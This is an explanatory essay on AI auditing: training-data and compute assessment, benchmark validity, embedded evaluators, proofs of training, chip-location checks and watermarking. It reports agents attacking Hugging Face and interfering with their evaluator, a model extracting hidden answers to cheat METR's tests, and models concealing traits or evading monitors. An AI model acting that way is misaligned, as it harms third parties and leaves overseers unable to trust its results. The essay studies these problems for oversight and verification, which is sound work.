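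The lean towards assessment may also reflect practical limits rather than neglect of the other capacities. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and score the answers, but studying access or security in a foreign ministry requires the ministry's cooperation. Pozniak and Sania call assessment the most immediate entry point for technical researchers. Twelve papers are too few to show whether foreign policy is unusual in favouring assessment or merely at an early stage.

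## Assessment and access

Outsiders who want to assess an AI system need access to its training data, the model itself or records of how people use it. A developer testing its own model doesn't need permission, so its difficulties are mostly scientific. An academic or a regulator faces the same difficulties and must also obtain access.

Reuel and Bucknall want outsiders involved partly because developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products, and partly because companies may lack the capacity or incentive to do all the research that others need. OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help protect against blind spots. Developers still have legitimate reasons to limit access, since it can expose trade secrets or private information in the data, and an outsider could misuse a dangerous model.

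### Data and chips

Some documents are a problem simply because they are in the training data. Software can easily find American social security numbers, which follow a fixed pattern. Copyright infringement is much harder to detect, since it depends on how similar two texts are and on what the developer uses them for. Other documents are lawful but cause harm through training, as when a model trained on vaccine disinformation repeats it. To find those, a developer has to trace the model's behavior to particular documents.

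Ideally, researchers would measure a document's effect on a model by training the model again without it and comparing the two versions. Nobody can do that for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the difference, and the estimates that need less computation tend to be less accurate. A method called TRAK was meant to avoid this trade-off, but it requires training several versions of the model on different parts of the data. Its designers had tested it only on small models, and Reuel and Bucknall think it is unlikely to work for the largest ones.

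The size of training datasets makes even simple searches difficult. FineWeb, a public collection of English text, takes up 45 terabytes, about 28 times as much as the collection covered by ROOTS, one of the few search tools built for auditing training data. Some faults also appear only across a collection as a whole. If nearly all the doctors in a collection are men, the model may learn that doctors are men even if every page is unobjectionable.

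For compute, the main assessment problem is *workload classification*, or working out what a customer's chips are doing without reading the customer's data. Cloud companies already record general information about customers' jobs. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks in a regular rhythm, because the chips must exchange results after every step. When a company runs a finished model for the public, which is called inference, the load tends to rise and fall with the time of day. A classifier would use such patterns to distinguish training, inference, and unrelated work such as weather simulation.

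These patterns change as AI methods change. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust its weights according to the results. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, so from outside the training can look like ordinary use, and a classifier tuned to older training runs might miss it.

Customers may also try to fool the classifier by adding meaningless computation or dividing a job. Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP and splits the work equally among five cloud companies. Each company sees a training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, under the European threshold of 10^25. All five could classify their share correctly and still have no reason to report it. They could catch the developer by pooling their records, but this would somewhat reduce every other customer's privacy. How worried regulators should be depends on how efficiently developers can train one model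 on chips in widely separated places, which is another open question in the survey.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice computer, and it fails. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but fail because the tester worded the request badly, gave it no suitable tools, or asked for something it was trained to refuse. If the model succeeds, the tester knows that it can do the task. This is why Reuel and Bucknall say that behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, give a *lower bound* on its potential for harm. The model can do at least what it did in the test, and perhaps much more.

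Estimating a failure rate from tests has a similar limit to sampling a training set for unlicensed documents, and the calculation is the same. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 independent test answers and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.3%, the chance of that result would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

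Even the 0.3% bound depends on conditions that testers seldom meet, such as independence between questions. If the tester made her 1,000 questions by rewording 50 questions 20 times each, and the rewording made no difference, she effectively ran 50 tests, and the bound rises to nearly 6%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. A thousand harmless answers in English are weak evidence of how a model will behave in Swahili, since language models' ability and safety vary considerably between languages. They are even weaker evidence of how it will respond to people who are trying to cause a failure. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, which is consistent with the tester's results, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

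Testers can't try every possible input to a language model. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, had a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments, which allows about 10^94 different inputs of 20 fragments. A machine that had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10^26. Nearly all the possible inputs are gibberish, so testers need to cover far fewer to learn how a model behaves with ordinary users. But attackers have found strings of apparent gibberish that get past a model's safeguards, so testers can't ignore such inputs entirely.

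Testers therefore search where they expect trouble, a practice called *red-teaming*. They can use one model to write attacks on another and a third to judge the answers. Reuel and Bucknall found that thorough red-teaming still took a lot of human labour and missed many faults. They also discuss examining a model's weights and the activity they produce, which might reveal dangerous abilities that no prompt had brought out. As of April 2025, these methods were largely untested in practice.

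Researchers can test an evaluation by building a small model with a known flaw, called a *model organism*, and checking whether the evaluation finds it. If it doesn't, then its failure to find flaws in another model is only weak evidence that the model has none. This method probably won't help with abilities that only the most advanced models have, because researchers can't reproduce those in a small model.

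### What a score measures

A score can also be too high, and the best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Each comes from a report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before programmers fixed the problem, and must write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies tests it has not seen, including checks that nothing else has broken.

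*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it claims to measure, in this case skill at fixing software. *Ecological validity* is how well the results carry over to conditions outside the test, such as a programmer's daily work. A benchmark of small, fairly graded problems could have good construct validity for repairing Python code but poorly predict whether a model could design a payment system with a team.

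In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark had poor construct validity. It examined 138 problems that its earlier model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found that at least 59.4% were flawed. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

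That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI had picked the problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. A model that solved all the fair problems and none of the 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

Memorization, by contrast, raised scores, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for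 a later version of the software. These findings show that the models had seen some answers, but not how many points each model gained as a result.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard, explaining in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it gave a clearer signal. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with human supervision had flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and software engineers in a separate review had judged 249 broken.

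A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 did. Some of these tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Others had tests so strict that a model could pass only by guessing or remembering what they required.

Better tests would not settle whether the evaluation has ecological validity. OpenAI points out that the people who wrote the original reports were working together, often with long exchanges between them. A programmer who doesn't understand a report can ask its author, but the model has to guess.

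### Agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Reuel and Bucknall give several reasons why agents are harder to test than chatbots. Users can give an agent new tools and instructions after the tester has finished. Many agent benchmarks lack an adequate set of held-back problems, so developers can tune their agents to the published ones. Groups of agents may also do things that no member would do alone, and it can be difficult to tell which one was responsible.

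This last worry has become less hypothetical. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

Cheating by a single agent can be enough to ruin a measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated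 the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR had estimated between 75 and 350 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

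METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but the independent evaluator had to rely on the developer's evidence because its own measurements had failed.

Passing a test therefore sets a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model passed in the way the tester assumes. A model that steals the answer shows that it can steal answers, which is worth knowing, but not that it can do the task.

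### Getting at data and computing power

Giving an auditor a copy of a training set to search might break copyright or privacy law, and it would hand over data that cost the developer a great deal to assemble. Alternatively, the data could stay where it is. The auditor proposes a query, the owner approves it, and the auditor receives only the result. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records, works similarly and does not show researchers the raw records.

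This doesn't help if the developer never had the data. In *federated learning*, for example, a model learns from data that stays on many separate devices or servers. Hospitals might use it to train a shared model without showing one another their patients' records. Stronger privacy protection leaves less for an auditor to inspect, and Reuel and Bucknall list reconciling privacy with auditing as an open problem.

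Test questions can be too accessible. Publishing a benchmark lets anyone check a developer's score, but the questions may end up in the next model's training data. When one group wrote a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and matched it to the original in difficulty, some models scored much lower on it than on the original.

Researchers have tried several defences. They can put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in the files so that developers can find and remove those files, but this fails if someone copies the questions without the string. They can keep the questions private and run the tests themselves, but then the public has to trust them. Or they can publish the questions with the answers scrambled by a one-way mathematical function, a scheme called *hashmarks*. Anyone can scramble a proposed answer and see if it matches. The answers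 need to be hard to guess, since a cheat could scramble all four options of a multiple-choice question and see which one matches.

Evidence is mixed on how much a shortage of compute hurts academics. One survey that Reuel and Bucknall cite found that most academic researchers did not see compute as their main constraint, while other work found that a lack of compute limited their part in research on the most advanced models. Both findings could be true, since most academics don't work on those models.

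Public computing centres are the usual remedy. Their main obstacle is funding, but they also have technical problems. Common machine-learning software can lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved to hardware it wasn't designed for. The centres also need to check that researchers use the chips for their stated purpose, which again raises the conflict between workload classification and privacy.

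### Effects after release

A chatbot that passes a medical examination may still give bad advice to a patient who leaves out the most important symptom. To learn how a system affects people, researchers have to study it in use, over long conversations and in many languages. They can build simulations or run experiments with volunteers, but both are expensive, and neither shows what happens when millions of people use a system for their own purposes.

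The obvious evidence is the developer's record of conversations, which could show what people ask for and where the answers go wrong. A court might also need it to judge a claim that a chatbot harmed someone. As far as Reuel and Bucknall knew in 2025, no provider had made such records widely available. Some users have donated their conversations to public collections, but these users are unlikely to be typical and probably leave out embarrassing chats.

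Removing names does not make the records safe, because people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Even totals can reveal what one person said. Suppose a researcher may ask only how many users of a clinic's chatbot mentioned HIV. If the answer is 12 for all users and 11 for all users except one, she knows that person mentioned it. To prevent this, the clinic would have to refuse some combinations of questions or add random errors to the answers, which would make the answers less useful for research.

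It is also unclear who should provide the records. The clinic may have built its chatbot on another company's model, so each may hold only part of the information. Sharing the conversations could also reveal how the clinic's service works. The closest legal precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to give independent researchers access to data, but it has had difficulties in practice.

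### From black box to white box

Developers can give auditors different degrees of access to the model itself. Greater access lets auditors examine more but exposes the developer to more risk.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs only | Ask questions, attempt attacks, estimate failure rates | Someone trains an imitation on the outputs and uses it to design attacks that also work on the original |
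| Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, or permission to train the model further | Look for traces of particular training data; see whether a little extra training brings back dangerous behaviour | The probabilities reveal design details; extra training strips out safeguards |
| White-box: everything, including the weights | Search for attacks systematically; study how the model produces its answers; trace the cause of a fault | Theft of the weights, and with them the whole model |

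The table understates the risk of black-box access, since even ordinary customers can use a model's outputs to train an imitation of it. The added risk of the middle level is uncertain. Researchers have worked out the size of a commercial model's internal layers from its output probabilities, but it is unclear whether this does the developer much harm. Reuel and Bucknall want more work on both columns, so that developers and auditors can find the least access sufficient for a given audit.

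Black-box tests may reveal a fault without showing its cause, so they give developers little help in fixing it. They are also hard to repeat because companies often replace models without notice, and a researcher who wants to check an earlier result may find that the model is no longer available.

Testing inside a trusted execution environment could make the choice less stark, because it would keep each side's secrets from the other. It would have to be easy to set up and create no new security weakness. As of April 2025, there were preliminary protocols but no established practice.

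### Evaluators inside the companies

Even white-box access covers only the model, and some risks depend on what the company does with it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued that examining a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because a dangerous model might do damage inside the company months earlier. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors all its systems and how staff respond to warnings. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo said that final testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

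METR had reached a similar conclusion in June. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved less, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. An outsider who sees only test results can't tell whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better. METR said that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

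It did not have that access. OpenAI had supplied the model and a second version that METR calls "railfree", along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. The confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. METR says that the company checked only for confidential material and that the review changed no conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

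On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Part of this work is verification, since it tests the company's claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

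On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". For a review of a risk report in 2025, METR (2025) had received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The new arrangement went further, providing company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch.

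Anthropic has given up the right to block METR from publishing its findings. Accounts differ on whether the company can still insist on redactions. UA.News says Anthropic may "request" the removal of customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can "require" some redactions. Either way, METR can tell the public that material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, which is a marked improvement on its June agreement with OpenAI.

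Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but those inspectors work for a public authority with legal powers, and METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The terms also vary by evaluator. METR is the only one at the highest of three levels, and those at the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

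OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, but argued the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies had signed in September. Mowshowitz hoped this first phase would lead to the fuller access.

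These arrangements avoid some of the survey's technical problems by relying on contracts and trust. If a company trusts six people with laptops not to take anything, it doesn't need a protected chip to keep the weights secret. This works for a few chosen organisations, but it doesn't help academics whom no company has invited to examine a model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief and a co-author of the survey, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Even evaluators with excellent access would struggle if their benchmark were as flawed as SWE-bench Verified.

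In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. The European Union already has a more limited power to compel access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and request documents and other information from their providers. If the answers are insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

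## Verification

Unlike assessment, verification begins with a claim, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset. An auditor then tries to confirm or refute the claim. The claimant may be lying, so many verification methods borrow from cryptography, which deals with parties who don't trust one another. Verification doesn't establish whether the claim matters. For example, proving that a model was trained on a particular dataset doesn't show that the dataset is harmless.

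### Which data trained the model?

A finished model consists of billions of numbers, with no readable record of its training data. A verifier could repeat the training run and compare the results, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would need as much compute as all the developers combined.

An approach that requires less computation came from disputes over who owns a model. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof of learning*, in which a developer shows that it trained a model by keeping a record of the training, which someone who stole only the final weights would not have. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) defines the record as containing versions of the weights saved during training (*checkpoints*), information about the data used between them, signatures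 of that data, and the training settings. A verifier repeats the training from a chosen checkpoint and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the next one.

Researchers soon found ways to forge a proof of training with little compute. A thief can choose a supposedly random starting point that is already close to the stolen weights, or alter the training examples so that each update moves the model towards those weights. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) concluded that the evidence for the existing schemes' security was largely intuition and experiment, and identified types of attack that defeated them.

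*Proof of training data* is a harder problem. A *prover*, usually the developer, wants to convince a *verifier* that a model's final weights resulted from training on a particular dataset. A good protocol almost always accepts true claims and rejects false ones, even if the prover spends more compute on the forgery than on the original training. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the prover hands over the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier relies on two main tests.

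One test uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The prover must derive the starting weights and the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document therefore produces a different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints. The prover also can't craft data to steer the weights, because it must choose the data before it knows the weights at each step.

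The other test relies on the fact that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen. This advantage fades as training continues. The verifier samples 1% of the data claimed for each stretch of training and checks that the advantage peaks at the next checkpoint. Fabricated checkpoints, such as averages of two real ones, lack this pattern. Together, the two tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute. Choi and colleagues tried them on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published models with up to a billion.

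The verifier can't test for data she doesn't know about, so the memory test misses secret additions. To find those, she has to repeat parts of the training. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches between checkpoints. If a prover hid extra data in one of them and the verifier repeated two at random, she would redo 11% of the training for an 11% chance of finding it. Large additions leave a visible jump in the weights, so she knows where to look, but small ones may not. A novel of 100,000 words would fill about a quarter of one of that run's 18,000 updates. Choi and colleagues therefore say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

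They also concede other limits. Several attacks in combination might succeed where each would fail alone. The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist before training begins. The verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and sees the developer's data, weights and code. Shavit had sketched a remedy for this last problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The two sides would run the checks on a computing cluster that both trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage, and the verifier would see only hashes. In 2025 Reuel and Bucknall repeated most of these limits and included building a sufficiently trustworthy cluster among the open problems.

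A *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else, would avoid the need for such a cluster. A developer could commit to its data and weights by publishing hashes of them, then prove that training on that data produced those weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this would still expose the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the verifier has to know which computation the proof covers.

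The larger obstacle is speed. One system takes just under a second to prove each training update for a model with 10 million weights, less than a tenth the size of GPT-2. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes proofs of training as prototypes, although a 2026 preprint by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang claims in its title that such verification is possible for frontier training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) narrows the task to fine-tuning, which can take much less computation to prove if only a small add-on changes while the original model stays fixed.

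Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the work of verification to the developer. Their software runs during training and keeps a hard-to-alter log with fingerprints of the weights before and after each update and of the data used in it. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check the log's accuracy. On a model with about 2 billion weights, it slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

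If a developer slips undeclared data into *k* updates, the software has a 1 − 0.99^*k* chance of repeating at least one of them, which is 1% for one update, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. The novel could therefore go undetected if the developer used it in only one update. Backdoors are easier to catch when the poisoned data is spread over many updates, and Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for the amounts of data that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model.

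These figures hold only if the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the log, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program's code to protect it, but they acknowledge that its integrity is an engineering assumption. That may be enough for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard on which researchers certify their training runs. A state trying to hide a military training run would have far more reason to break the program, and more people to work on it. The tests also covered only models with up to 2 billion weights.

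### Where is the chip?

In 2025 Reuel and Bucknall wrote that nobody could know where an AI chip was or who owned it after it was exported, and that smuggling was straightforward. The leading proposal for verifying a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to reply to a trusted server. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

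Suppose an American company may sell chips to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur but not to China. To check where a chip is, officials place a trusted server in the city. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signal travels there and back, so if the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip is at most *c*·*t*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply after 10 milliseconds gives the limit of 1,500 kilometres mentioned earlier. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres, but the larger figure is safer because smugglers might use a radio link. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 25 through fibre.

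A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't speed it up, so the chip can't seem nearer than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow one might mean smuggling, a congested network or a badly placed server. The time the chip takes to sign the number also matters, since every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to its maximum possible distance from the server. Officials would want a server close to each approved site, and would have to treat persistently slow replies as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of an offence.

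Officials can narrow down a chip's location by timing its replies to several servers. Each reply time sets the farthest the chip could be from that server, so the chip must lie where the circles drawn at those distances overlap. This holds even if a smuggler delays the replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes converting each reply time into an estimated distance and using past measurements to pick the most likely location. This can be more precise, but a smuggler could shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others.

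Location checks depend on each chip's secret key. Smugglers who extracted the key could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur by having a computer there sign on its behalf. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore argues that stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that this kind of chip tracking was two to four years away and called it relatively imprecise. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimated that it was about one year away and rated it highly effective. They describe a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because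 unplugged chips can't respond.

Physical inspection has the opposite strengths to timing checks, but a determined smuggler can fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A replica can't sign a random number, so a timing check would have raised an alarm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using timing checks continuously and adding video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

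Location checks leave two gaps. Unless officials query every chip, an owner could keep a few in Kuala Lumpur to respond and sell the rest. Reuel and Bucknall mention a possible remedy, a puzzle that only a large number of chips in the same place could solve in the time allowed. A Chinese customer could also rent chips over the internet without the chips ever leaving Malaysia. To detect that, officials need to know who the customers are and what they are computing.

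### Is this the model that the auditor tested?

A customer may have no way of knowing whether an AI product still uses the model that an auditor examined. Reuel and Bucknall sketch a solution using trusted execution environments. The developer loads its whole system, including any input and output filters, into protected chips. After the audit, the chips issue a certificate identifying exactly that system, and the auditor files it in a public registry. The customer can then request a certificate with each answer. Software compares it with the registry and warns of any mismatch, much as a browser warns about a website without a valid security certificate.

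Running everything inside protected chips is slow, which in 2025 limited the scheme to a few critical systems. Developers also change their products often. If a developer updates its system weekly and an audit takes a month, customers will never use a certified version. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, judge that protected chips can already handle some analyses of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that current versions can't securely run models with 405 billion or more without prohibitive overhead.

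Zero-knowledge proofs would let customers check that an answer came from the audited model without trusting a chipmaker. The developer publishes a hash of the audited weights and sends with each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The main difficulty here too has been the amount of computation required, but methods have improved. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT prove a single pass through the model, which produces one token (a word or part of a word). An answer of 500 tokens would take 500 proofs, each covering a longer text than the last. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once.

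*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a lighter method than a full cryptographic proof. The developer commits to the weights and to every intermediate value in the calculation, and the verifier checks some of them. The verifier needs to know the network's architecture but doesn't see all the weights. Sampling can't give the near-certainty of a full proof, but it may be adequate for a company that answers millions of questions and would be badly hurt by being caught once.

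Similar methods can certify facts about how a developer trained a model. With ZkAudit, a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can then request a calculation on the hidden data, such as how many documents match a list of novels, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. Confidential-PROFITT lets a developer prove that it trained a model under stated fairness constraints, but it works on decision trees, which are far simpler than language models.

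### Did a machine make this?

Reuel and Bucknall distinguish marking content when a system generates it from detecting unmarked content afterwards. A simple scheme shows why images are easier to watermark than text. In a picture of a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, a secret key assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, and the generator changes the pixel's brightness by that amount, which no viewer will notice. The detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its assigned value and adds the results. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50, the total for an unmarked picture is near zero, with a standard deviation of 50,000. The total for a marked picture is about a million, or 20 standard deviations, compared with fewer than six for the 200-word watermarked passage described earlier. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its size would still leave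 ten standard deviations, provided the detector could work out which part it had.

An attacker can still damage a watermark by adding noise or having another system redraw the picture. Reuel and Bucknall cite work suggesting that watermarks may also be easy to fake. If so, a politician embarrassed by a genuine recording could have someone add a watermark and then dismiss the recording as fake. Two similar models might also produce watermarks that nobody can tell apart, in which case a watermark would not reliably show which company's system made the content.

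Software that looks for signs of AI in unmarked content has sometimes performed poorly in independent tests, and detection gets harder as generators improve. In 2025 Reuel and Bucknall called the AI Act's detection requirements "currently unrealizable" with the tools then available. The European Commission's code of practice has since set out the steps providers should take, but following them doesn't by itself make a mark harder to remove.

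Another option is to attach a signed record of where a file came from, for which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity is developing standards. Anyone can strip the record from a file, so it is of little use against someone who wants to pass off a fake as real. It may be more useful for genuine material, because a news agency that signs its photographs has good reason to keep the record attached, and readers could learn to expect it. Reuel and Bucknall leave open how a detector should treat photographs edited with AI tools, which are neither entirely genuine nor entirely fake.

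### Can tests verify that something is absent?

The claims so far concern facts that leave some trace, such as a location or a computation. Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, examine claims that a model *lacks* something, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. They argue that AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of such absences, but that behavioural tests can't supply it, because a model that hides a trait whenever it is being tested produces the same results as a model without the trait. They conclude that regulators are treating tests as proof of something the tests can't prove. They call the result *fragile assurance*, and stress that a fragile claim may still be true.

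They accept that behavioural tests are often enough to check narrower properties, such as bias, resistance to specified errors, or whether a model has a particular ability.

To measure the mismatch, Seth and Sankarapu compared two levels of access for each of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. One is the level that the accepted evidence assumes, and the other is what outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Green means that evaluators had enough access, amber that special arrangements could close the gap, and red that the tools in wide use could not. These are their seven main cases:

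| Instrument | Evidence it accepts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | Behavioural tests and documents | Amber |
| California's SB-53 | Behavioural tests and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify and related framework | Behavioural tests | Green/amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behavioural tests and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Behavioural tests and documents | Amber |
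| Council of Europe AI Convention | Behavioural tests | Amber |
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019 baseline) | Behavioural tests | Amber |

The ratings don't follow from the definitions. SB-53 accepts the developer's own tests and documents, which require the two lowest levels of access, yet it is rated red. Seth and Sankarapu justify this by saying that tests and documents can't establish the absence of hidden objectives. This repeats the second premise, so the table applies the argument without adding independent evidence for it. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they count four red entries where their full table shows three.

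The argument doesn't need the table, but its second premise is strictly true only of a model that hides perfectly. Suppose a deceptive model reveals itself once in every 1,000 tests. It would have about a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000 independent tests, so a clean record would be good evidence against this kind of deception. If it revealed itself once in a million tests, it would have about a 99.5% chance of passing all 5,000, and a clean record would be almost no evidence against deception. The value of behavioural tests as evidence therefore depends on how reliably models recognise them, which researchers can study. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without examining a model's internals.

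The best objection is to the first premise. SB-53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, and a regulator can check whether they did so. The condition that models have no hidden objectives is Seth and Sankarapu's inference, which they call the law's "implicit technical assumption". They acknowledge that many of these instruments may deliberately ask for a responsible process because nobody can guarantee the outcome, as regulators do in other fields, but they respond that the legal texts still claim more than the process delivers. For SB-53, at least, the objection seems stronger than their response, since a duty to report on a risk is not a claim that the risk is absent. Their advice that laws should state what tests can and can't show would be sensible either way, because the public may read a completed report as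 proof of safety.

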